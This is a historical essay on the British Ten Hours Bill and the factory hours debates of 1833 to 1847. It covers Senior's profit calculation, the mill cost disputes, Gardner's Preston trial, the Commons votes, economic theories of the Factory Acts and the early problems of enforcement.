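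Senior imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital. Of this, £80,000 was in the building and machinery, and £20,000 was circulating capital, which paid for materials and wages until the yarn was sold. The mill ran for eleven and a half hours a day on average, because Saturday was shorter, and sold £115,000 of goods a year. Dividing the day into 23 half-hours gave £5,000 of sales for each. He then allotted them as follows:

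- Twenty half-hours, or £100,000, replaced the capital.
- One half-hour, or £5,000, made up for wear and obsolescence.
- The last two half-hours, or £10,000, were the net profit.

Senior concluded that cutting the working day by one hour would eliminate a mill's net profit, and that cutting it by an hour and a half, to ten hours, would leave the mill unable to cover even the wear of its machinery. The Spectator repeated the calculation that June.

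Senior's mistake was to treat the £100,000 as a fixed cost. A mill does not replace its building and machinery every year, and he had already allowed £5,000 for their deterioration. He also wrote that the £20,000 of circulating capital turned into goods and back into money in "rather more than two months", or about five times a year. Five times £20,000 is £100,000, so the sum makes sense only as a year's spending on cotton, coal and wages. A mill that closes early spends less on cotton and coal.

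The next table reworks Senior's example. He did not divide the £100,000 between materials and wages, so the split here is invented. Figures are rounded to the nearest £10.

| Per year | 11½ hours | 10 hours, Senior's method | 10 hours, materials and wages fall with output | 10 hours, materials fall, wages do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Materials | £75,000 | £75,000 | £65,220 | £65,220 |
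| Wages | £25,000 | £25,000 | £21,740 | £25,000 |
| Wear and obsolescence | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | loss of £5,000 | £8,040 | £4,780 |

A ten-hour day costs the owner about a fifth of his profit if he pays by the piece, so that wages fall with output, and about half if he has to pay the same weekly wages as before. The whole profit would vanish only if less than about £38,000 of the £100,000 fell with output. That is very unlikely in a cotton mill. In one mill's accounts, which a Manchester spinner gave to Marx in 1871, raw cotton alone made up about four-fifths of all costs.

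DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, says Senior's blunder was failing to see that shorter hours require less working capital. Senior did see that longer hours require more. He wrote that a thirteen-hour day would need about £2,600 of extra circulating capital, exactly in proportion to the added hours, but he did not reduce the capital for a ten-hour day. Even for the longer day he counted the £2,600 only once, though the mill would spend it about five times in a year. That is about £13,000 of extra costs against £15,000 of extra sales, so profit would rise by about a fifth, whereas Senior said it would more than double.

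Marx similarly objected that a mill running for fewer hours uses up less cotton and machinery. He also made a mistake when he calculated how much unpaid labour the owner would still get from a ten-hour day, because he cut the day by an hour and a half but took only one hour off the unpaid part.

Horner, the most knowledgeable critic Senior had at the time, doubted the 10% profit figure but not the calculation Senior based on it. He agreed in 1837 that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences". But he warned that mill owners always tried to show how little they made, and normally counted 5% interest as a cost before they mentioned profit. He pointed to the fortunes of men who had started with nothing but borrowed money. Senior answered that he had told his informants to include interest, and that only one had claimed more than 10%. Neither man had good data, since Senior relied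 on people with a reason to understate their profits and Horner looked at the successful owners in a trade where others went bankrupt.

Senior was right that expensive machinery loses money when it stands idle. He also expected mills to invest more in machines relative to materials and wages, which would strengthen their motive for long hours. But his forecast of ruin depended on his faulty calculation. In 1855 a factory inspector remarked that if Senior had been right, every cotton factory in the kingdom would have been running at a loss since 1850. According to Marx, Senior later supported the factory laws energetically.

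### The reformers open their own books

In an 1842 pamphlet, William Kenworthy, a Blackburn manufacturer who favoured a ten-hour day, calculated that cutting the working week from 69 hours to 60 would add three-eighths of a penny to the cost of a pound of yarn and a quarter of a penny to the cost of a yard of cloth. John Fielden cited these figures in the Commons in 1844 and asked whether the trade was so near ruin that an extra farthing a yard would destroy it.

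Lord Ashley used mill accounts in the same campaign. In May 1844, according to Hansard, he said he could find only four arguments against a ten-hour day, all in a petition from Manchester: that output would fall, fixed capital would lose value, wages would drop and prices would rise. The Spectator's *Postscript* noted that the debate focused more on economics than earlier ones had.

Most of the disagreement came down to which costs counted as fixed. Toms and Shepherd worked out what each party's figures implied for every pound of yarn:

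| Source of the estimate | Fixed cost per lb | What it treats as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoole and his ally Birley, 1833 | 1.250 pence | Rent, rates, insurance, fixed salaries |
| Greg, 1833 | 1.782 pence | All the costs he listed except wages |
| Horner, a Manchester mill, 1842 report | 1.254 pence | Interest, machinery depreciation, rent, rates, insurance, staff kept on during stoppages |
| Horner, a Bolton mill, 1842 report | 0.763 pence | Interest on buildings and machines, their deterioration, rates, insurance, salaries |
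| Kenworthy, 1842 | 0.300 pence | A small part of overheads |
| Ashley, 1844 | 0.293 pence | Interest on fixed capital only |
| The Ashworths' reply to Kenworthy | 3.781 pence | Taxes, insurance, salaries, wear and tear, all interest |

Spreading 0.3 pence of overheads over 13% less yarn adds less than a twentieth of a penny per lb, far less than the three-eighths Kenworthy estimated. The rest presumably comes from paying operatives much the same wages for a shorter week. If so, his estimate was more cautious than it appears from the 0.3 pence alone.

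The Ashworth brothers never published their reply to Kenworthy. Toms and Shepherd found it in one of the brothers' ledgers, on a sheet headed as calculations for a ten-hours bill, along with unusually detailed accounts of the mill's actual expenses. The two researchers sorted those expenses for one quarter of 1845 into fixed and variable costs and arrived at 1.856 pence per lb, or about £2,500 a year. The brothers had put the annual figure at £4,872 in their reply.

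Toms and Shepherd conclude that the reformers were nearer the truth, but their evidence is not conclusive. Their reworked figure for fixed costs is about half the Ashworths' and about six times Kenworthy and Ashley's. It also assumes that machinery depreciates less when it runs for less time. Owners had told the commission that new inventions made a machine obsolete whether it ran or not. To the extent that they were right, the true fixed cost was higher. Comparisons between mills are also imprecise, because a pound of fine yarn takes much longer to spin than a pound of coarse yarn.

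The effect on the Ashworths' profit is more informative. Their mill made a profit of £2,712 a year after covering £2,502 of fixed costs, so its sales exceeded its variable costs by £5,214. A cut from 69 hours to 60 would reduce that margin to £4,534 and the profit to £2,032, a fall of 25%. This is close to the result of correcting Senior's example. A small rise in the cost of cloth could take a large share of a thin profit, which explains how Fielden could talk of a farthing a yard while other owners were alarmed. The Ashworths therefore had good reason to oppose the bill, though they could have survived the loss.

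### The trial at Preston

Greg, Senior and Kenworthy all assumed that a mill's output would fall in proportion to its hours. On 20 April 1844 Robert Gardner, a cotton manufacturer, began to test this by cutting the working day at his two large Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven.

Many owners already believed that a mill could not produce as much in eleven hours as in twelve. They told Parliament that their overlookers allowed no time to be wasted and that operatives could hardly pay closer attention. Horner had reached the same view by reasoning. He thought a competent owner would already have found the fastest speed at which he could run his machines without breakages and bad yarn, and that operatives on piece rates would already be working as hard as they could sustain.

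Marx reports that after about a year Gardner was getting the same output at the same cost. The clearest figures come from the weaving department, where nobody had altered the machinery. Weekly earnings there averaged 10 shillings and 1½ pence between January and 20 April, and 10 shillings and 3½ pence from then to the end of June. If piece rates and the type of cloth stayed the same, the weavers were producing about 11% more per hour.

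Gardner's workpeople met in the spring of 1845 to discuss the results, and The Spectator reported the meeting. The bookkeeper had compared the ten weeks before hours were cut with the ten weeks after. Weavers were earning a penny a week more for each pair of looms, spinners were earning twopence more, and workers on day wages were earning the same as before. Sickness had fallen, and for six weeks no spinner had been absent through illness, which had never happened before. A weaver said his department would choose ten hours even for somewhat lower wages. His wife also worked in the mill, and the extra hour at home was already saving them money.

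Gardner was probably also the manufacturer who had tried longer hours in his Manchester warehouse in the 1820s. The Peel Web's *A Wise Factory Owner* reprints a letter of 1845 in which he said he planned to cut the working day to ten and a half hours and did not fear a loss. He wrote that his workers had produced more bad work in the last hour or two of the old working day than in the first nine or ten, whereas Senior had argued that a mill made its whole profit in the last hour.

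The trial had serious weaknesses as an experiment. Gardner had no comparison mill that kept to twelve hours, and he compared winter and early spring with late spring and early summer, when the light was better and people were ill less often. The bookkeeper admitted that changes in the kinds of yarn made an exact comparison difficult. He and the superintendent of the carding room said that the machines had not been sped up, but Marx says that the spinning and carding machines ran 2% faster. Even if Marx is right, 2% accounts for less than a quarter of the extra hourly output needed to make up for the lost hour.

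Nobody involved was neutral, either. The letter's writer had favoured shorter hours for about twenty years. The operatives knew that Parliament was debating a ten-hour day and that good results would help their cause, and they gave their accounts in front of the manager and all the overlookers. At the end of the meeting, they asked Gardner to join them in petitioning for a Ten Hours Bill. People can work unusually hard for a few weeks when something depends on it, but this is a weaker explanation for a whole year of good results.

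Marx says Horrocks and Jacson, another firm, tried the same thing with similar success, which makes a fluke less likely. But owners who volunteer for a shorter day are probably those who expect it to work, and a mill that loses nothing by going from twelve hours to eleven may still lose something by going from eleven to ten. Horner still changed his mind, and ten years later he cited his earlier opinion as an example of how badly he had underestimated both machines and workers. Toms and Shepherd think the Preston results persuaded him to support Ashley in 1844, which seems early, since the trial had only begun that April.

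### How the owners lost control of the figures

Opponents of the ten-hour day supplied almost all the mill accounts that mattered in 1833. Cowell could question their figures, but the ten-hours movement was boycotting the inquiry and put forward no mill owner with accounts of his own. Greg could choose the mill, the year and the definition of a fixed cost.

By the 1840s manufacturers as a group could no longer keep mill costs private. Each firm owned its books, and no manufacturers' association could stop a member from publishing them. Only a few needed to do so, such as Kenworthy and Gardner, who wanted a law partly for commercial reasons. Horner was also collecting costs from individual mills by then, because his work as an inspector gave him access to their accounts. Opponents could hardly object that a mill's costs were private, since they had made those costs their main argument against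 the bill in 1833.

Toms and Shepherd think the ten-hours movement would have won later, or won less, without this information. That is plausible but hard to show from two episodes a decade apart, because so much else in politics changed between them. Members of Parliament had Kenworthy's figures in 1844 and still kept the twelve-hour day. But by then the dissenting owners had made the cost of a shorter day something Parliament could check. Once Kenworthy put it at a farthing a yard, the Ashworths could no longer simply predict ruin and had to answer with calculations from their own ledger.

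## Who supported the Ten Hours Bill and why it passed in 1847

The House of Commons voted down a ten-hour day in 1833, in 1844 and in May 1846, when the Bill lost by ten votes. In May 1847 it passed by 63. Members heard much the same arguments about wages, profits and foreign rivals in 1846 and 1847, so the result probably changed because of who supported and opposed the Bill and what had happened to its opponents between the two votes.

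### The ten-hours coalition

In the autumn of 1831 Richard Oastler urged factory workers to form and run their own short-time committees in every manufacturing town and village. According to The Peel Web's *The Factory Question*, most of the people who joined were Tory and radical operatives and tradesmen, while the money came from Anglican clergymen, Tory squires and some industrialists. The committees copied the organisation of the Methodists, who grouped their chapels into circuits. Their supporters marched to York at Easter 1832 and held a huge rally on Wibsey Moor in July 1833. Oastler paid so many of the central bills himself that he went to prison for debt.

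Creighton (2021), in *The Ten Hours Movement and the Working-Class Family in Mid-Nineteenth Century Britain*, notes that the movement also included artisans and handloom weavers, whom no factory bill covered. He sees the movement as a defence of working-class family life against the mills. Weavers and artisans also had a more practical reason to join, since trade unionists of the time widely believed that shorter hours would spread the available work among more people.

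Oastler aimed his comparison with slavery at people who already hated colonial slavery. Evangelical Christians had campaigned against it as a sin that a planter's profits did not excuse. If a child in a Bradford mill was also a slave, they could hardly accept a mill owner's profits as an excuse. The comparison was loose, because mill owners could not buy or sell their workers. But Oastler was talking about children, and even Leonard Horner did not regard the younger ones as free agents.

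The campaign's leaders differed in politics and religion. Oastler was a Tory Anglican, and Fielden was a Radical from a Quaker family. Of the manufacturers who helped the campaign, Charles Hindley and Joseph Brotherton sat in the Commons as Liberals, while John Wood was a Tory. The Peel Web reports that many bishops turned out in the House of Lords to support the 1847 Bill.

Landowners may have had a less religious motive. The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which kept bread prices and farmland rents high, and manufacturers led the campaign to repeal them. A landowner who felt accused of starving the poor could respond by criticizing conditions in the mills. *The Ten Hours and Sugar Crises of 1844* (Stewart, 1969) quotes the *Morning Chronicle*, a Whig newspaper, accusing a Tory rival of supporting shorter hours merely to delay the repeal of the Corn Laws.

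The accusation was partisan, but it had some truth in it. In 1833 Richard Potter, who opposed the Ten Hours Bill, predicted that almost everyone who had spoken for it would also oppose repeal of the Corn Laws. But as Hansard's *Factories regulations* records, Colonel Robert Torrens had just argued for both the bill and repeal. He said the Corn Laws already cheated the labourer of part of his wages, so Parliament owed him something in return. Lord John Russell, the Whig leader, combined the two causes in much the same way in the 1840s. Neither man can have supported shorter hours to protect the Corn Laws.

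Some mill owners also supported the Bill. Fielden employed between two and three thousand people, and said that if the Bill destroyed manufacturing he would be voting for his own ruin. Throndson's *A Question of Principle or Degree* cites a newspaper report from the summer of 1847 that the Fieldens were working their mills for eleven hours and paying their day hands for twelve. William Beckett, an MP for Leeds, told the Commons in 1844 that of 78 firms consulted, 47 favoured ten hours, the other 31 were divided between ten and eleven, and none refused eleven. Nearly 300 mill owners in the West Riding of Yorkshire had already signed a petition saying they feared no harm from a ten-hours law.

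Scottish owners were much more hostile. According to a letter that one member read to the Commons in February 1847, reprinted in Hansard, they were unanimously threatening to run their mills for only eight hours a day and cut wages by a third. By the owners' own argument about idle machinery, this would have cost them a lot of money, so they probably made the threat in anger.

### The votes from 1833 to 1847

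| Date | Question | For shorter hours | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1833 | Ten hours for everyone under 18 | 93 | 238 |
| 18 March 1844 | Remove "eight" as the evening hour when work must stop | 179 | 170 |
| 18 March 1844 | Put "six" in its place | 161 | 153 |
| 22 March 1844 | Twelve hours for young persons and women | 186 | 183 |
| 22 March 1844 | Ten hours for young persons and women | 181 | 188 |
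| 10 May 1844 | Eleven hours, then ten from October 1847 | 159 | 297 |
| May 1846 | Second reading of the Ten Hours Bill | 193 | 203 |
| 3 May 1847 | Third reading of the Ten Hours Bill | 151 | 88 |

In 1833 Lord Althorp, the Whig chancellor of the exchequer, beat Lord Ashley by proposing a shorter day than Ashley's for children under thirteen and a longer one for everyone older. Several members who voted with Althorp described his plan as the lesser evil. William Cobbett, the radical journalist who sat with Fielden for Oldham, remarked that England's greatness had turned out to depend on little girls working two extra hours a day. Ashley then handed his Bill over to Althorp, whose version became the Act of 1833.

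The next serious attempt came in March 1844, when Sir Robert Peel, son of the manufacturer who had proposed the first Act, was prime minister. His home secretary, Sir James Graham, had introduced a bill with a twelve-hour day. Ashley moved that the working day end at six in the evening instead of eight, which would leave about ten hours of work after meal breaks. He won by nine votes. Russell and many other Whigs voted with him, although their own government had refused a ten-hour day in 1833. The free-trade leader Richard Cobden wrote to his brother that they had changed sides "to spite the Tories".

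The next morning Ashley met five or six large manufacturers and some operatives to look for a compromise, according to his account to the Commons in Hansard. Three days later members rejected both a twelve-hour limit and a ten-hour limit on the same night. The Spectator's figures add up to 369 votes in each division, so at least five members must have voted against both. Beckett and William Aldam, the two members for Leeds, had spoken for an eleven-hour limit.

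Graham withdrew his bill, brought in a nearly identical one and treated it as a question of confidence, so Peel would resign if Ashley won again. When Ashley moved his clause in May, he reminded the House, according to Hansard's *Hours of Labour in Factories*, that it had voted three times for less than twelve hours only seven weeks earlier. He lost by 138 votes. He had about twenty fewer votes than in March, but his opponents had over a hundred more, so Peel seems to have won mainly by bringing in members who had stayed away before. Ashley's clause would have started the ten-hour day in October 1847, only seven months earlier than the Act that eventually passed.

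By 1846 Peel had decided to repeal the Corn Laws, and most of his party had turned against him. Ashley had also come to favour repeal, but his Dorset constituents had elected him to defend the Corn Laws, so he gave up his seat in January and Fielden took over the Ten Hours Bill. The Bill lost in May by 193 votes to 203, as listed in Hansard.

Revenge on Peel gained the Bill some votes from the protectionists, the Tories who wanted to keep the Corn Laws. People often use the protectionists' anger to explain why this vote was so close, but the names of the MPs who changed sides do not suggest that it transformed the Bill's support. The protection leader, Lord George Bentinck, and the Earl of March both voted against Ashley in March 1844 and for Fielden's Bill in 1846. Lord Mahon, Lord Jocelyn and Benjamin Hawes moved the opposite way, supporting Ashley in March 1844 and voting against the Bill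 in 1846.

The Bill passed its third reading in 1847 with 42 fewer votes than it had received when it was defeated a year earlier. According to the names printed in Hansard, only about seven of the 203 members who had voted against it then now voted for it, and more than a hundred of the others did not vote. One badly attended evening doesn't explain the result, because the Bill had also won large majorities at earlier stages that spring.

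### Why the opposition faded

Peel fell in June 1846, days after the repeal of the Corn Laws. His successor, Russell, and the new home secretary supported the Bill, but the chancellor of the exchequer voted against it. A divided cabinet could not threaten to resign over the question. Peel still voted against the Bill in 1847, but he was out of office and could no longer threaten to resign if it passed. That threat had turned a narrow lead into a heavy defeat in 1844, so his fall is probably the most important reason the Bill passed when it did.

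Repeal of the Corn Laws had also weakened one of the better arguments for delay. Peel's government had wanted to see the effects of free trade before limiting adults' hours any further. In 1844 Peel pointed out that textiles made up £35 million of Britain's £44 million in main exports, and a free trader could reasonably say that operatives needed cheap bread before they could afford to earn less. Russell admitted in 1846 that a shorter day might lower wages, but he expected repeal to offset this by increasing demand for labour.

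George Muntz, a Birmingham manufacturer, mentioned a rumour that the free traders had promised the operatives support for shorter hours in return for help against the Corn Laws. If they had, their leaders did not keep the promise, since Cobden and his ally John Bright both voted against the Bill in 1846. Cobden also complained that short-time men had broken up free-trade meetings.

The slump of 1847 also helped the Bill pass. Cotton was expensive, demand was weak, and many mills were already on short time. An owner who could sell only eight hours' worth of yarn a day would lose nothing that month from a ten-hour limit. One supporter of the Bill told the Commons that adult factory workers had averaged less than ten hours a day over the past decade.

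His average, even if correct, was a poor argument. A mill that ran twelve hours a day in good years and seven in bad ones might average nine and a half, but a ten-hour limit would take two hours from every day of the good years, when it made most of its money. Still, owners and members deciding whether to travel to Westminster for one more vote may have thought more about the mills standing idle at the time.

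The popular unrest of 1831 and 1832, when huge crowds demanded reform of Parliament, made members more anxious to appear responsive. In 1833 one supporter of Ashley's Bill told the reformed House that it had little popularity to spare, and Richard Fryer, a member for the new borough of Wolverhampton, warned of revolution. But the Reform Act of 1832 had also given seats to manufacturing towns, and Althorp praised the good sense of their members during the debate in which he defeated the ten-hour day. Reform may have made a factory law more likely, but it did not produce a majority for Ashley's Bill.

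In August 1842 strikes against wage cuts stopped mills across Lancashire and Yorkshire. Many of the strikers also demanded the People's Charter, the Chartist programme of votes for all men. In March 1844 the Whig politician Charles Buller, with these districts in mind, argued that something must be done about the dangerous and wretched condition of the great towns. Hindley told the House that if Parliament refused to act, workers might one day unite to force shorter hours on their employers.

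Other members drew the opposite lesson. George Bankes, who spoke for the Bill in 1846, praised the operatives for not striking over their hours and said a strike would have made him doubt the justice of their cause. Chartism also took up time and energy that operatives might have given to the short-time committees. Fear of disorder cannot easily explain why members voted for shorter hours in March 1844 and against them in May, when the towns were no calmer.

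### Did large steam mills gain from the limits?

The economist Howard Marvel thinks historians have given humanitarians too much credit. In *Factory Regulation* (1977), he argues that Parliament passed the Act of 1833 to benefit large textile manufacturers, who ran their mills on steam and wanted to raise the costs of smaller rivals that used water power.

Suppose a steam mill runs for twelve hours a day, 300 days a year, or 3,600 hours. A mill on a river loses 30 of those days to drought and flood. To keep up, it has to run for thirteen hours and twenty minutes on each of the other 270 days. A twelve-hour limit costs the steam mill nothing, but it cuts the river mill to 3,240 hours. If the trade as a whole then makes less yarn, the price rises and the steam mill earns more without changing anything. (These numbers are invented.)

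The rules for children added to the difference. Water mills employed a higher proportion of children, by half in some districts and by as much as 200% in others. Althorp admitted that his plan would require two relays of children, working in succession. Unlike a mill in Manchester, a mill in a village of a few hundred people could not find a second set of children nearby.

Marvel's theory predicts that large steam mills would support the law and that small water mills would oppose it and bear most of the burden. Some of the evidence fits. Courts penalised small mills disproportionately once the Act was in force, and Throndson found in the journals of the House of Commons that petitioners were still asking Parliament in 1850 to let water mills make up time lost to drought. The theory also offers an answer to why Parliament protected factory children a year before it passed the harsh Poor Law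 of 1834, which it would not have done if it had simply become kinder, a puzzle raised in Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor*.

The title of that essay comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell more illegally. Large mill owners could likewise have gained from a law that evangelicals promoted for religious reasons. According to the essay, this is plausible, but Marvel probably doesn't prove it.

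The penalties, for example, could mean that big owners influenced enforcement, or just that small mills broke the law more often. Marvel was not certain which. People can also gain from a law without having caused it, and in 1833 the manufacturers in the Commons showed little sign of getting what they wanted. William Bolling, a cotton manufacturer who represented Bolton, opposed both Ashley's plan and Althorp's, and asked for a year's trial of the existing law with proper inspectors. Mark Philips of Manchester preferred Althorp's plan to Ashley's, but perhaps only as the less damaging of the two.

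Bolling suspected that some supporters of shorter hours had a commercial motive. He said he had told a group of spinners that many of those consenting to a ten-hours law meant to hire two sets of young workers and work the men for twelve or fourteen hours. He offered to give their committee the names in private. Nobody can check the claim now, but an owner with such a plan would have needed many children nearby, which again would have favoured mills in towns.

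The theory works less well for 1847, because a ten-hour limit also restricted the many steam mills that a twelve-hour limit had not affected. In the example above, the steam mill would drop to 3,000 hours and the river mill to 2,700. The steam mill would keep its lead, but its owner would lose a sixth of his output and would gain only if the price of yarn rose enough to cover that loss.

Owners did not always divide as Marvel's theory suggests. William Stansfield, who had a large woollen business, told the Commons in 1847 that the Bill was especially dangerous for small manufacturers, because they could not afford new machinery to make up for the lost labour. On Marvel's reasoning, he should have welcomed this harm to smaller rivals, but he voted against the Bill. Holland Hoole, who used his cost figures to oppose the ten-hour day in 1833, also fits the theory poorly, since he was a Manchester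 man. Robert Hyde Greg's opposition fits better, because his Quarry Bank mill ran on water. So does the support of William Kenworthy and Robert Gardner, who had mills in large towns and some commercial reasons for wanting a law.

John Heathcoat, the main employer in Tiverton, also voted for the Bill. He made lace, a trade that the factory law did not cover, so his vote is weak evidence of what owners would accept for their own mills.

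### Did the spinners want higher wages?

The economists Gary Anderson and Robert Tollison argue that adult male operatives, especially the skilled spinners, supported the Acts because limiting the work of women and children made labour scarcer and so raised men's wages.

Many operatives said they expected this. In a March 1844 debate, reported in Hansard's *Hours of labour in factories adjourned*, an opponent of the Bill read out evidence that workers had given to the royal commission in 1833. One worker compared the shorter day to taking away two men out of every twelve, and thought that within three months the rest would be earning as much for ten hours as they had for twelve. About twenty witnesses agreed with him. Another would have cut the day to eight hours if people were still out of work, and believed the principle would hold even for a one-hour day.

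To earn the same weekly wage working ten hours a day instead of twelve, a man needs 20% more for each hour. He can get it if customers will pay more for yarn, or if owners will accept less profit and cannot easily replace him. The witness who was willing to go down to one hour had clearly overlooked these conditions. But the others were describing an ordinary restriction of supply, and Oastler had told Sadler's committee that wages would rise after a battle between masters and men. He thought the masters might profit too, because they were ruining one another by producing too much.

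The men also complained about competition from women. Ashley protested in 1844 that the factory system replaced men with women at half the wages. If the men wanted to reverse this, a law that made women less useful to employers would have suited them.

The ten-hour limit probably did little, however, to give men an advantage over women, since the campaign's whole plan was for the men to stop when their helpers did. Henry Ward, the member for Sheffield, did argue in 1846 that the Bill would defeat its supporters' aims. He warned that owners might keep the men for twelve hours and bring in two shifts of helpers, which would drive women out of the mills and into needlework for sixteen or eighteen hours a day. A spinner who paid his own piecers, or had his own children working beside him, could also lose money when the law limited their hours.

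Other operatives told members of Parliament that they would accept lower wages. A deputation assured Bankes in 1846 that any loss would be more apparent than real, because a wife with more time at home could save the family money. This argument suited a politician worried about the cost, just as the prospect of higher wages suited an audience of fellow workers. The weaver in Gardner's mill who preferred ten hours even at somewhat lower pay was at least speaking from experience of an eleven-hour day.

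The spinners' interest in wages therefore explains much about who ran the short-time committees and why the campaign lasted so long, but less about why the Commons passed the bill. Most operatives could not vote, and Cobden told the Commons that its members represented employers more than workers. The spinners still needed members like Russell, who supported them although he thought a shorter day would mean lower wages.

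### When working families support a ban on child labour

Parents and their children could have opposite interests in a factory law, and so could neighbouring families. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2003) uses a model to explain when most workers will support a ban on child labour.

In the model each family has one parent and *n* children. An unskilled parent earns the wage *w*. A child who works does a fraction *l* of an unskilled adult's work, and a child who goes to school earns nothing and costs the family *p*. The family therefore has

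- *w*(1 + *nl*) to spend if the children work,
- *w* − *pn* to spend if they go to school.

A ban takes away the children's earnings, *nlw*, but it also makes unskilled labour scarcer, as Mill had argued in the *Examiner*, and so raises the adult wage to *w*′. Parents weigh the higher wage and the benefits of schooling against their children's lost earnings. They choose their family size when young and cannot change it afterwards.

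Suppose, again with invented figures, that an unskilled adult earns 10 shillings a week, a child earns 2 and school is free. A family with one working adult and five working children earns 20 shillings a week. If a ban on child labour raised the adult wage to 14 shillings, the family would lose 6 shillings a week, and the parent would probably oppose it. In a country where most families are like this one, a ban lacks majority support, and young couples keep having large families because children can earn money.

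Now suppose the ban has been in force for a generation. Children bring in no income, so couples have two and send them to school, and each family lives on an adult wage of 14 shillings. If Parliament lifted the ban, new couples would start having large families again and sending the children to work, and the adult wage would fall back towards 10 shillings. A family with two children could then earn 10 shillings from the parent's work and 4 from the children's, the same total as before. Its children would lose their schooling for no gain in income, so the parent votes to keep the ban.

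Either situation will continue unless something from outside disturbs it. The same people with the same machines could end up in either, depending on the law they started with.

Doepke and Zilibotti think technology can move a country from one state to the other. If new methods raise the wages of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones, schooling becomes a better investment, and some young couples decide to have fewer children and educate them. These couples no longer depend on children's wages, but other people's children still hold down the wages of adults like them, so they want a ban on child labor. Once these families are a majority, the ban passes, and support for it keeps growing as more couples choose small families. Machines that do away with special jobs for children have a similar effect.

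Employers can change their minds as well. A ban costs them money by leaving them with fewer unskilled workers, but it gives them better-educated workers later. As production comes to need more skill, this benefit grows, and some owners may stop resisting the law or even support it.

The model explains why many working people opposed limits on child labour, which the wage theory alone does not. Doepke and Zilibotti cite the historian Hugh Cunningham's finding that child labour's strongest defenders in Lancashire came from the working class, which embarrassed trade union leaders. In the mill villages of the American South, men whose whole families worked in the mill also tended to oppose restrictions. Using data from 125 countries between 1960 and 1990, Doepke and Zilibotti found more child labour where families were larger, even after allowing for income and the importance of farming. They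 present this only as a correlation, since poverty or custom could cause both.

Doepke and Zilibotti's account fits the timing of the 1847 Act rather poorly, because British birth rates did not begin their long decline until the 1870s, a generation after the main textile Acts. They acknowledge that humanitarian groups did much to bring about the first laws and that unions mattered more in the second half of the century. Their account is more convincing for the Act of 1874, which raised the minimum age in textile mills from eight to ten, than for the 1847 Act, which limited the hours of women and teenagers. Their model also implies that a majority will want to keep a restriction once it exists, yet Parliament lowered the minimum age in 1844, although the same Act cut children's hours.

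Doepke and Zilibotti assume that children compete with unskilled adults, and they state that unskilled workers would never support a ban if children made adults more productive instead. Mule spinning is a harder case for their theory, because children there both competed with adults and made them more productive. A piecer might eventually take a spinner's job, but until then the spinner could not work without a piecer. Adults in such a trade could want a shorter day for everyone and still oppose a ban on child labour, and many of the operatives seem to have held this view.

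### What the division lists can settle

The historian William Aydelotte's dataset, *British House of Commons Roll Call Data, 1841-1847* (1992), records members' votes in 186 divisions of the 1841–47 Parliament, along with each member's background, constituency and business interests. In an earlier article, *Voting Patterns in the British House of Commons in the 1840s* (1963), he described the connection between how members voted and who they were as substantial but "far from complete".

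Landowners, Whigs, Tories and manufacturers all appear on both sides of the division lists for 1844 and 1846, so the Bill was not just landowners' revenge on manufacturers or one party's attack on the other. The lists can also show when individual MPs changed sides, as Bentinck and Mahon did.

They are a much weaker test of Marvel's theory. A proper test would require knowing which members owned mills, how large the mills were and whether they ran on steam or water, and few members owned any. A member with no mill might still vote as the largest employer in his constituency wished. Throndson quotes a claim that the politics of Lancashire depended entirely on how many spindles and looms Tory and Liberal employers ran. That is surely an exaggeration, but a landowner's vote could sometimes represent a manufacturer's interest.

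Some members voted for the Bill without wanting it to succeed. Muntz voted with Ashley in 1844 and said that if this encouraged the government to withdraw its own bill, it would be the best vote he had ever given. In 1833 Fryer thought that a factory law might stop the country's manufacturing altogether, and that the masters would then at last join the people against the Corn Laws. Henry Labouchere, a minister who opposed the Bill, told the House in 1847 that he knew of members who had voted for ten hours instead of eleven because they expected the experiment to fail sooner.

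Many members missed any given vote. Aydelotte counted 815 men who sat at some time in that Parliament, including replacements, and none of the divisions he studied included more than three-quarters of them. Scheduling caused some of the absences. When the Bill was due for its second reading in February 1847, John Temple Leader complained, according to Hansard, that an earlier division was unfair because it fell on a Wednesday, when members expected to deal with railway bills and other private business.

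The Bill passed in 1847 mainly because over a hundred of the MPs who had defeated it in 1846 did not vote on its third reading. Some had left Parliament or died. The voting lists don't show how many of the others had changed their minds, how many thought a ten-hour limit harmless while the mills were on short time, and how many stayed away because they expected to lose.

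## How inspectors made the hours limits enforceable

For 31 years after the first Factory Act, passed in 1802, hardly anybody enforced the limits on hours. The later Acts worked better, mostly because officials learned by trial and error which rules they could check, and then persuaded Parliament to base the law on those rules.

### Why the Acts of 1802 and 1819 failed

The Act of 1802 relied on local volunteers. Each year the justices were supposed to appoint two visitors with no connection to the mills, who could enter at any time and report what they found. Parliament admitted in the *Factories Act 1833* that the justices had not done this properly, and that owners had evaded the law partly because no officer had the special duty of enforcing it.

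The Act of 1819 left enforcement to the same justices. In practice a case needed somebody to complain, and the law offered informers half the fine, or £5 to £10. That was a lot of money for an operative, but few tried to earn it. Hutchins and Harrison explain that outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the people who worked there could give evidence, and anyone who testified against his master lost his job and could not find another in the district. Spinners who employed their own piecers would also have been informing on themselves or their workmates. Parliament also shortened the time allowed for a complaint, from three months to two in 1825 and to three weeks in 1831.

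If a case did reach court, the magistrate might own a mill himself. In 1825 Parliament barred mill owners, their fathers and their sons from hearing factory cases, and in 1831 it extended the ban to their brothers.

Nobody could prove a child's age, either. Robert Owen's draft had required a baptismal record or other evidence, but Parliament left this out of the Act of 1819. From 1825 an employer was not responsible for hiring an underage child if a parent declared the child old enough, and parents who needed the wages had an obvious reason to say so.

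Some spinners in the towns around Manchester who had three piecers sent them out one at a time while the other two did the work of all three. This let the spinner work an hour or more beyond the limit. If anyone complained, the master could point out that he had let the children go. Large firms later used the same method on whole workforces.

Severe penalties do not deter offences that witnesses are too scared to report. Reformers nevertheless wanted heavier punishments. Lord Ashley's bill of 1833 would have doubled the fine for a second offence, then trebled it and added a prison term for a third. Richard Oastler had recommended flogging and the pillory.

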